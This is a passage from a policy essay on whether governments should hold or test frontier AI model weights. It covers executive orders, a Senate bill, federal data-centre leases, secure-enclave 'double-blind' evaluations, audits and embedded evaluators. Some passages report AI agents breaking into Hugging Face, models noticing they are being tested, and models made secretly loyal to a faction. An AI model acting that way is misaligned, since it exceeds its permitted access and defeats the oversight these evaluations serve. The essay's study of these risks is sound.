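The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or any requirement that companies get government approval before developing or releasing a model. If the NSA finds a model dangerous, officials can warn the company and try to persuade it to wait, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. The administration has gone further by other means. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

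The same briefing identifies several ways the voluntary system could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, including for an SL5 testing site, so agencies have to carry it out with their existing funds.

### Whether the government receives the weights

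The public text of the order does not require a company to hand over weights. It uses the word "access", which a company could provide by letting examiners send questions to a model on its own servers. The terms of the 2024 agreements quoted by the Congressional Research Service also promise only "access". CAISI often receives versions with their safeguards removed, but even these can stay on the developer's machines while government staff use them remotely.

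The order does not rule out a transfer of model weights. It requires protection against insider theft, safeguards for intellectual property, and cybersecurity measures. The government would need all of these if it stored a model, but they would also make sense if officials received only confidential documents and test results, so they are weak evidence that the government expects to hold weights.

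Tinfoil, an outside observer, writes that developers sometimes give CAISI, UK AISI and METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) more privileged access than ordinary customers have, but that the amount varies and can be too little. It says companies hold back mainly because of the risk of leaks. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in this problem, but its explanation is consistent with the federation's warning that CAISI could not safely host weights without a much more secure site.

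American testers probably receive access to models while companies usually keep the weights. Los Alamos holds the weights of an OpenAI model, but it received them so that its scientists could use the model in their research. This is a practical problem for supporters of a testing site, because companies have little reason to hand over weights until a secure site exists, and Congress has little reason to pay for one until companies agree to use it or the law requires them to.

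The government still needs security when its testers use a remote connection. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target if they collect sensitive details about models and information on cyber threats. A foreign spy would learn a lot from a list of software flaws that a new model had found, even without the model. Some secure computing for testers is therefore worth having however they access the weights, though it need not be an SL5 core full of AI processors.

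### What Britain has

The Federation of American Scientists puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of UK AISI's, and the Associated Press estimates an eighth. By these estimates, UK AISI has some $80–100 million a year, which is within the range the federation wants the United States to spend on CAISI+.

Britain also has plenty of publicly funded computing power. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. This is more than ten times the federation's upper estimate for a testing site. But Isambard-AI is a university-run machine for public research, and it is far less secure than an air-gapped building designed to keep out foreign intelligence services, so having enough chips to test a frontier model does not mean a country has a safe place to keep it.

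UK AISI, its parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre have set up a joint research programme on protecting model weights, according to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*. They want strong protection that does not make the computers slower or less available. The programme covers the computing systems on which developers build and run advanced models, so its results could help private data centres as much as a state testing site.

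UK AISI's access to models still depends on what developers agree to provide. The institute has also tried a method that gives it more than ordinary use of a model without requiring the developer to hand over the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in which special hardware protected both sides' secrets during a safety test. If that method becomes reliable, the institute may have less need for its own secure site.

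### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Two US senators, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed to make testing compulsory. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 September 2025, would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems.

Developers would have to take part and hand over material when the department asked for it. PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists code, model weights and training data among the material officials might request. The bill goes much further than Executive Order 14409, under which a company can decline to provide anything.

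A developer could not put a system on the market until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports that companies that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day, which would come to at least $365 million over a year. For a company with a valuable new model, the ban on selling it could matter more than the fine.

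The bill's supporters and critics can reasonably disagree about whether this amounts to regulation. The Energy Department would send Congress a detailed recommendation each year on how the government should oversee advanced AI, which suggests that the senators see the programme partly as a way to gather evidence. *Review* (2025), from the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, describes the programme as regulation in practice, because companies would have to supply information or pay penalties, and predicts that it will grow into an active regulatory effort.

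The blog also points out that the bill provides no new funding, so the Energy Department could demand the weights of several frontier models without any extra money for a safe place to keep them. The federation's memo sets out a budget for a secure site but leaves the question of compulsory access to a White House study of existing emergency powers, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

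The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day the senators introduced it, and as of June 2026 there was no later action on record. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

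## The view that private data centres should be secured under government conditions

Some people want dangerous models to stay in private data centres and the government to make those more secure, because a state that builds its own has to buy machines and hire engineers that companies already have. Microsoft alone was on track to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, according to IFP. The government would offer companies things they can't easily get for themselves, such as land, quick permits, electricity and intelligence about foreign spies. In return, it would demand security that the companies would not otherwise buy.

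Unlike emergency custody, a secure private data centre could also protect the weights from the first day of training.

### Special Compute Zones

IFP, which also supports state-owned prototypes, made a detailed proposal of this kind in early 2025. It called for "Special Compute Zones", regions where the federal government would help companies quickly build very large clusters, which are groups of linked computers that can work on the same task. Each cluster would draw at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times what the biggest AI clusters used at the time. The zones would eventually supply tens to hundreds of gigawatts across the country.

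Electricity is the government's best offer because companies lose so much money while they wait for it. IFP estimated that a data centre built with H100s cost about $45,000 per processor, or $11,250 a year over four years, while electricity cost only about $550 per processor a year. A month's delay to equipment already bought therefore wastes about $940 per processor, enough to pay for more than a year and a half of electricity. A company might well accept strict security conditions if it could switch on its chips sooner.

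The government has several ways to shorten the wait for power. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. IFP wants the president to use the Defense Production Act to move data-centre orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers', and to lend money for new kinds of power plant. Zones on federal land would also face fewer local controls. IFP thinks the act might allow agencies to waive environmental reviews for the most urgent projects, although past projects under the act had to complete them.

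In exchange, everyone who builds, operates or uses the data centres would have to invest in protection against the most sophisticated attackers. The protection would cover equipment suppliers, staff, hardware and networks. IFP lists seven existing government standards as a baseline, including the Defense Department certification level that deals with state-sponsored hackers. Another standard limits each user to the data and tools that a particular task requires.

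IFP admits that these standards are incomplete for AI data centres, so a company could meet all seven and still lose its weights to a leading intelligence service. Newer work, such as the draft SL5 standard, could fill some of the gaps. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of IFP adds that the government should quickly develop better specifications. Under his proposal, the government would also help companies directly by vetting staff, guarding shipments of equipment and staging mock attacks on the sites.

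### How a shared condition changes the incentive

Suppose, hypothetically, that strong security delays a new cluster by six months and government help speeds it up by eighteen. A company that adds the security without the help falls six months behind its rivals. If it builds in a zone, it gets both and finishes a year earlier than it would have with neither, and every rival in the zone has to do the same security work. A rival outside the zone avoids that work but loses the eighteen-month gain from government help.

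The bargain therefore works only if the help outweighs the burden of the security. If strong security took two years in this example, companies would be better off declining the bargain. It also does not cover existing data centres, which hold the models that spies could steal today.

### What Executive Order 14141 required

The United States briefly adopted a version of this bargain. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centres. The companies would pay for construction, own the facilities and pay a fair market price for the land.

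The departments had to write several duties into the leases:

- Companies would follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which expressly covered model weights. The Commerce Department would choose the standards after consulting defence, energy and intelligence officials.
- Owners or operators of the data centres would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to help it evaluate models for national-security and other significant risks.
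- They would work with the government on recurring assessments of what the models meant for national security, and give it access for security work on terms at least as good as the market's.
- They would report who had invested in the site and its models, and limit the involvement of anyone whom the departments considered a security concern.

The Defense Department also had a year to issue rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. The Energy Department would then impose much the same rules on its own land, as far as the law allowed.

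These duties applied to models that a company developed, ran or stored at the site, so a company could avoid them by doing all its work with a model elsewhere. The order's approach fell between the voluntary testing of Executive Order 14409 and the compulsory testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because a company would accept evaluation as a condition of leasing the land. The lease terms did not make a model's release depend on the results, and the departments could leave out a duty if they judged that it conflicted with national security or the public interest.

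IFP thought the order's security requirements were too weak and that the order did too little to speed up permits. It also objected to requiring companies to match their demand with new clean power, because gas would have to supply much of the electricity in the near term. It asked the incoming Trump administration for a new order that would fix all three problems.

### What replaced it

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 and issued Executive Order 14318 in its place. The new order deals with two of IFP's three complaints. It directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits, and supports gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment. Projects can qualify for loans, grants or tax incentives if, for example, the sponsor commits at least $500 million or the project adds more than 100 megawatts of demand.

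The *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) dropped the security conditions. Its full text, available in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, does not require companies to protect model weights or let the government evaluate their models. The government still provides its part of the exchange but no longer requires anything comparable from the companies. Individual departments can still put security terms in a lease, but the order does not require them to.

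### Leases on federal land

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites for AI data centres, according to *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), an announcement from the nuclear-energy programme GAIN. In September the department issued the first request for bids under Trump, for the Idaho site, according to its announcement *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Biden's order was no longer in force by then, so these leases will not test its security terms.

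The U.S. Department of Energy offered about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, some of it on the site of a Manhattan Project uranium enrichment plant. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) lists "secure and scalable infrastructure" among its aims, but also calls for rapid construction "to meet commercial market needs". It bans "entities of concern" and includes a review of bidders' foreign connections. These checks can keep out a tenant with ties to a hostile state, but they do not determine how well an acceptable tenant protects its model weights.

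Federal land is also not always well protected. One of the two Oak Ridge areas is beside the national laboratory but outside its fence, and a state highway runs through it. The Energy Department says this area has no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions. A company there would have to build its own defences against foreign agents, much as it would on private land.

The Savannah River project had gone further by mid-2026. NNSA (2026) chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power. This was not a final award, and any agreement still had to pass safety and security evaluations. The data centre would be a fifth of the minimum size for a cluster in a Special Compute Zone.

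NNSA's announcement named no AI developer. If Amentum builds the data centre and rents it to a developer, security terms that bind only Amentum may not cover the company that owns the weights. IFP's proposal avoids this problem by placing requirements on users as well as builders and operators. A lease could also cover users by requiring Amentum to impose the same terms on its customers.

Executive Order 14318 also tells the Defense Secretary to lease suitable land on military bases, "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe. A guarded perimeter might also help protect a tenant's model weights, but the phrase creates no specific duty to protect them from hackers or dishonest employees.

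In a May 2025 comment, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, urged the Energy Department to use its land to strengthen data-centre security. It called the sites a unique opportunity to do so and argued that the department should develop robust controls with other agencies and companies.

### RAND's study of 31 sites

The government's bargaining power depends on how useful its land is. In *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026), RAND compared 31 candidate sites. The Defense Department owned 12, the Energy Department owned 17, and private industry supplied the other two.

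RAND first assessed the military sites on energy supply, energy systems, supporting inputs, environmental conditions and governance. It then estimated what it would cost, in today's money, to power a 1-gigawatt data centre at each of the 31 sites, using four different combinations of power generation. It also varied its assumptions about the data centre's size, borrowing costs and cooling needs to see whether the ranking of the sites changed.

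Almost none of the federal sites had enough existing power generation for a gigawatt-scale data centre. Sites in the south-west did best in most scenarios and several in the north-east consistently ranked lowest, but no site was best under all conditions. Energy infrastructure cost about as much as building the data centre. This can be consistent with IFP's low figure for electricity, because IFP compared annual power bills with a total that included the very expensive chips.

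The findings weaken the case for using federal land to bargain with companies. A company that leases a typical federal site still has to pay for a power plant, as it might on private land, so fast permits, loans and priority for scarce equipment are more valuable offers than land. The 5-gigawatt clusters that IFP wants would need far more new generating capacity than the data centres in RAND's main estimates.

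RAND also held a workshop in which 14 people from government and industry worked through an imagined crisis at a federally approved site. In the scenario, local opposition, lawsuits and disputes over infrastructure grew into overlapping legal, political and security problems. Federal ownership may limit what local authorities can forbid, but residents may still object. RAND recommended formal guidelines for these partnerships, including on who is responsible for security, which suggests that the government had begun to offer leases before it settled that question.

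### Whether companies could build elsewhere

The government can attach security conditions to the use of federal land only if companies want to build there. An American company that can find power on private land can refuse the terms and build there instead. Executive Order 14318 makes this easier because some of its help with permits and finance extends to projects outside federal land. To bargain over security, the government would have to attach conditions to that help too, or use other leverage such as its own purchases of AI services.

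Companies can also build abroad. Gulf states offer cheap fossil fuels and large sovereign wealth funds that can pay for construction. IFP replies that companies need American engineers, that American intelligence agencies can better protect sites at home, and that US export controls on advanced chips make foreign projects risky. The last argument is now somewhat weaker because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule IFP cited, a January 2025 cap on the number of chips many foreign data centres could receive.

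The government's bargaining power will probably also shrink with time. Fist accepts that market forces will eventually solve many of the energy problems, but he wants the government to act because AI companies are working to a much shorter timetable. If he is right, the government can get the most security in return for its help while turbines and grid connections are scarce, and it loses some bargaining power with every permit or loan it grants without conditions.

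Another weakness is that one president can cancel another's terms, as Trump did after six months. Congress could make them last longer. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* notes that Congress has full authority over federal land and can attach conditions to its use by law. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wants Congress to make data centres on this land obey state and local permitting rules, but Congress could also set conditions for model security. In *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*, the institute opposes leasing federal land for data centres altogether because it sees no clear public benefit from the AI boom.

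### Who would check the security

A company that has promised strong security still has a reason to save money on it once its data centre is built. Outsiders would find such cuts hard to notice, since a badly guarded data centre runs as well as a secure one until there is a theft. Biden's order specified who would choose the security standards, but its lease provisions did not name an inspector to check whether companies were following them.

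IFP proposes that a government red team regularly attack the data centres, as in the exercises of its SL5 sprint. The results would be much better evidence of security than a company's own report. A successful attack would prove that a site had a weakness, but a site that withstood one could still be vulnerable to a different team or a longer attack.

Inspectors also need a penalty that the government is willing to use. The obvious penalty is ending the lease, but officials who consider a data centre vital to the national economy will hesitate to close it over a failed test. IFP points to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Under that law, the Commerce Department can require regular security reports and take back money from companies that break their commitments.

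The current leases may give the government less to take back. The Energy Department expects projects at Idaho to be viable without direct government funding (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). Without a subsidy to recover, the department would need to negotiate fines or other graduated penalties into the lease before the company started to build.

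## The view that models can be tested without giving the state their weights

A model that stays in its company's data centre still needs testing, and some researchers think examiners can do this without taking a copy of the weights. They argue that each extra copy is another that could be stolen. They therefore think examiners should test the model where it is held, or both sides should send their secrets to a sealed computer whose contents neither can read.

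How much an extra copy of a model's weights adds to the risk of theft depends on who keeps it. For example, a company might have a 5 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen (the figures here are invented). If it gives a copy to one SL5 testing site where the chance is 1 per cent, the chance of a theft from at least one of the two places rises to about 6 per cent. If it instead gives copies to four institutes that guard them only as well as it does, the chance rises to about 23 per cent. The risk of theft is therefore a much stronger argument against sending weights to every examiner who asks than against sending them to a single, very secure site.

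Examiners also have secrets to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that current methods of outside testing are especially bad at protecting them. An examiner who tests a model over the internet shows the company every question, and those questions can end up in the next model's training data. That model might then score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

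A government's test questions may contain weapons secrets, so a leak could expose them as well as spoil the test. Officials therefore don't want to send the questions to the company, which doesn't want to give them its model's weights.

### How a secure enclave works

The proposed solution is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer that runs approved code on data the machine's operator cannot read. Some Intel and AMD processors can create enclaves, and Nvidia's H100 was the first AI chip that could.

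The maker burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to produce digital signatures, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

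The chip also records which software the enclave has loaded. It computes a hash of each layer, a short number that changes with any change to the software, and signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. The attestation is useful only if people know which hashes to expect, so the software should be public and anyone should be able to rebuild it and get the same hashes.

Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a test in roughly these steps:

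1. The company and the examiners agree on a test, and one of them starts and pays for the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side requests an attestation and compares it with the hashes of software it trusts. If they differ, it sends nothing.
3. The company sends its weights and the code that runs the model, through an encrypted connection. The examiners send their questions and the code that scores the answers.
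4. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the two have chosen. The host then shuts it down.

The review in step 4 matters as much as the hardware, because an enclave would run a program that copied out the weights as reliably as any other. But the code under review may contain trade secrets, so the designers propose letting each side black out parts of its code while software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include operations such as adding two tables of numbers and exclude any that could send data out of the enclave.

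### The trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI tried an early version of this approach in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial ran in an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in place of its own models, and UK AISI used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of secret questions.

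Each organisation also published a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents, so a researcher could write and try out the test code without seeing the real material. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, the enclave ran it, and the researcher who had proposed the test received the result.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) puts the running time at under two hours. But according to the organisers' own report, the whole process of writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this.

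The trial shows that a company and a government body can agree on a test and run it under joint control. It provides little evidence about how fast or secure testing a frontier model would be. The trial used GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters, and five questions, far too few for a real examination. Mistral Large 4 is at least 700 times larger. Nobody had a reason to attack the enclave, since the model and the questions were already public. UK AISI could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide, and Anthropic could see the test code.

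Beers and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote that larger models would need significant engineering work but that the basic research problems had been solved. The organisers were more cautious, warning that when many chips work together, the timing of messages between them could reveal secrets about the model, and that researchers still had to deal with this.

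### The first tests with real secrets

In August 2026 Google announced that its partners had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights are secret, with questions that Google was not allowed to see. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain the need to hide the questions by comparing the test to an exam, where a perfect score means nothing if the student has seen the questions beforehand.

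One set of questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. It covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial had not reached the central goal of protecting real confidential material on both sides.

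The weights were well protected, partly because they never left Google's own cloud, but the questions were less well protected. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran, because Google's engineers did not have time to replace all of the company's private code. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild Google's version of the operating system to check its hashes. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the examiners had to trust the company whose model they were testing.

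AVERI could reasonably accept those terms for a set of safety questions, but a nuclear weapons laboratory probably could not for secrets about bomb design. The laboratory would want an independent service to check the attestation, and perhaps to run the enclave on its own machine.

According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, the human work of legal agreements and code review is now the main thing slowing these tests. The US government is also trying the method. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has announced a collaboration that will use OpenMined's software to evaluate AI systems.

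### Attestable Audits

An examiner who has tested a model can't easily tell whether the company later sells the same one. A state testing site has this problem too, because officials can't see what the company puts on its servers after giving them a copy to test.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution in which the company and the auditor load the model, the questions and the test code into a fresh enclave. The enclave produces a single overall score and an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of all three. This record goes into a public log. When the company later offers the model to the public, it runs the model in another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they do not match. Each user can then get proof that the answer came from the audited model.

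The last step works only if the company serves its customers from enclaves. That would be a large change, but there is some interest in it. Anthropic and the security firm Irregular have published a white paper on using this kind of hardware to protect a model's weights while it runs.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of AI chips. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with an uncompressed one on an Nvidia L40S, an AI chip.

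| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, same hourly price, no enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| AI chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine, but the lack of an AI chip raised it far more. Schnabl and colleagues give an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of an AI chip, but that is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, their table gives about 48 times. At the prototype's speed, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the AI chip.

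Enclaves on AI chips should add much less overhead, though estimates differ widely. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system could bring the overhead down to about five times. Both OpenMined trials cite Nvidia's own figure of less than 5 per cent for its H100 chip. Neither estimate comes from a test of a model spread across many chips. Even a fivefold overhead might be acceptable for a short safety test, but a company would be very reluctant to bear it for every customer.

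### Auditors inside the company

An enclave can show how a model answers a set of questions, but someone has to inspect the company itself to find out whether it guards its weights properly or lets an untested model run freely on its own network.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors regularly examine AI companies, much as accountants examine a company's books. The auditors would check the company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with outside standards. They would see how the company trains its models and divides its computing power, read records of its decisions and interview staff. They might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and only part of the team might see it.

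Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best that auditors achieve today, and the paper recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company.
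- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

Today's audits therefore can't rule out that a company is deliberately misleading its auditors. Having the weights would not rule this out either, because a state laboratory could study a model for months without learning that the company had ignored a warning from its own staff or was already using a more dangerous model internally.

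Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want automatic monitoring between the larger reviews. An auditor with a standing arrangement at the company can do this much more easily than a laboratory that receives one copy of a model. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that audit AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

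### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026 the idea came closer to being put into practice. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI progress. The first step of his plan was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI promised to do something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both companies also signed a White House accord that month, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

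Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before its release, as outsiders usually have, is too late because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before then. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says no test of the finished model could have caught this. It also warns that a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo isn't neutral, since it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing also applies to a state testing site that receives only finished models.

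Anthropic was the first of the two to announce such an arrangement in detail. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

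The last restriction matters to anyone who hopes embedded evaluators could inspect weights freely, because weights may reveal the architecture, and a company that hides the architecture has good reason to restrict the weights too. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment really requires them. METR has also had to separate the team from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

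Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can black out information in a few narrow categories. METR can publicly disagree with a deletion, as long as it doesn't reveal what was deleted. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. An intermediate tier will give evaluators more information than SecureBio gets and let them publish without approval.

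These terms took some negotiation. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while Anthropic chose its own evaluators and invited them in. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The Federation of American Scientists wanted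 80 to 150 technical staff for CAISI+, although those staff would test models from several companies.

### What a state site would change

A state site would remove some of the weaknesses of these methods, but by asking the company to trust the state instead.

An enclave depends on its chip maker. If the secrets in the chips leak, or the maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, an attestation proves nothing. The lowest layers of software are also private, so outsiders can't check them. A government that tests a model on its own guarded machines doesn't need an attestation to know what it is running, and its secret questions never leave the building. It still buys chips from the same few makers, but in an air-gapped room it would be much harder to use a hidden flaw to send anything out. Other governments may value testing on their own machines more than the American government does,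 since the AI company, the cloud and the chip maker may all be American.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues list several ways researchers have broken enclave protections, including side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing, and memory aliasing, which makes two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. Some attacks need access to the machine itself. Guards at a state site or a private data centre could keep outsiders away from it, but they cannot protect an enclave from the organisation that employs them. If the enclave is in a government building, the company's weights are safe only if the hardware can withstand the government's own experts, who may be among the best attackers in the world.

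Scale is the clearest advantage of a state site. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one H100, whereas one copy of Mistral Large 4 needs at least 14. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several AI chips, and in 2026 Trask, Messing and colleagues still described large groups of linked enclaves as the next step. A state site could run the largest models now on ordinary clusters if it accepted that its own technicians could read the weights, but the company would probably object. For now, the company can offer remote black-box access to its largest models or admit evaluators to its offices, and the choice depends partly on which tests need white-box access.

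Both approaches still require the company's consent. Beers and Toner point out that in every use of OpenMined's system up to 2025, the owner of the AI system could refuse any question, and they suggest that legislation should require companies to allow important research. A new government building would not change this, because companies can also decline testing under Executive Order 14409. If Congress made testing compulsory, it could require companies to accept tests in an enclave or examiners in their offices. Companies would probably resist this less than handing over their weights, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require.

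## The view that the state should not hold frontier models

Some people object to the state holding a frontier model at all, even briefly or only for tests. They make three arguments. The first is that custody would give a government too much power. The second is that it would be pointless, because freely available models soon catch up. The third is that a government could often get the weights only by force, which is legally doubtful and might drive developers away.

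### Concentrated power

A government that wants to watch or coerce a whole population has always needed many people to do it, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper. AI could remove much of that need. Suppose a state wants to read everything that 300 million people write, and each person writes 5,000 tokens of messages a day. RAND's upper figure for the cost of running a model in 2024 was half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, processing all the messages would cost $7.5 million a day, or about $2.7 billion a year. A human reader would need about 15 minutes for each person's daily messages, so the state would have to employ more than nine million readers full time.

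Existing law may not forbid such a search, because legislators wrote it when nobody could carry one out. Anthropic raised this problem in a dispute with the Defense Department that began in autumn 2025. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company's existing ban on these uses was only a contract term. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used its models. A developer may therefore never learn that a government has broken such a term.

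Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case in which a single project, close to the US government, does all Western work on AGI. Without a Western rival, the project could keep its best systems for itself, and few outsiders would have the expertise or motive to expose misconduct. Someone inside could also more easily make the models secretly loyal to one person or faction. Forethought thinks all this would make a coup more likely and could, at worst, lead to a permanent dictatorship.

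If the state held frontier models, judges and legislators would have to restrain an executive with far better tools than their own. Congress could write rules for the project, but Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had "huge amounts of power". Forethought considers competition a stronger restraint, because a company has to sell access to survive, while a government can reverse its own policy.

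Supporters of a state site can answer that the government's copy need not be the only one. OpenAI kept offering o3 to the public while Los Alamos ran it. The other branches of government can also have the same tools as the executive. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced an agreement to supply a government version of Claude to Congress and the courts as well. Even for a single national project, Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the models and sell access to them, and restricting the project's right to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such limits would hold, but calls the overall case "very unclear" and only tentatively guesses that centralisation would do more harm than good.

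The danger also doesn't disappear if the state holds no frontier models. A few companies would still hold the strongest ones, and voters can't remove their executives. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against concentrated power, accepts that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. A government that wanted to read its citizens' messages could probably do much of that with an ordinary model that anyone can download.

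This answer works well for a hosting or testing site, but much less well for emergency custody, where the purpose is to keep everyone else from using the model. Officials could promise to store the weights without running them, but the public would then depend on whoever checked that the facility's operators kept that promise.

### The short lead over open models

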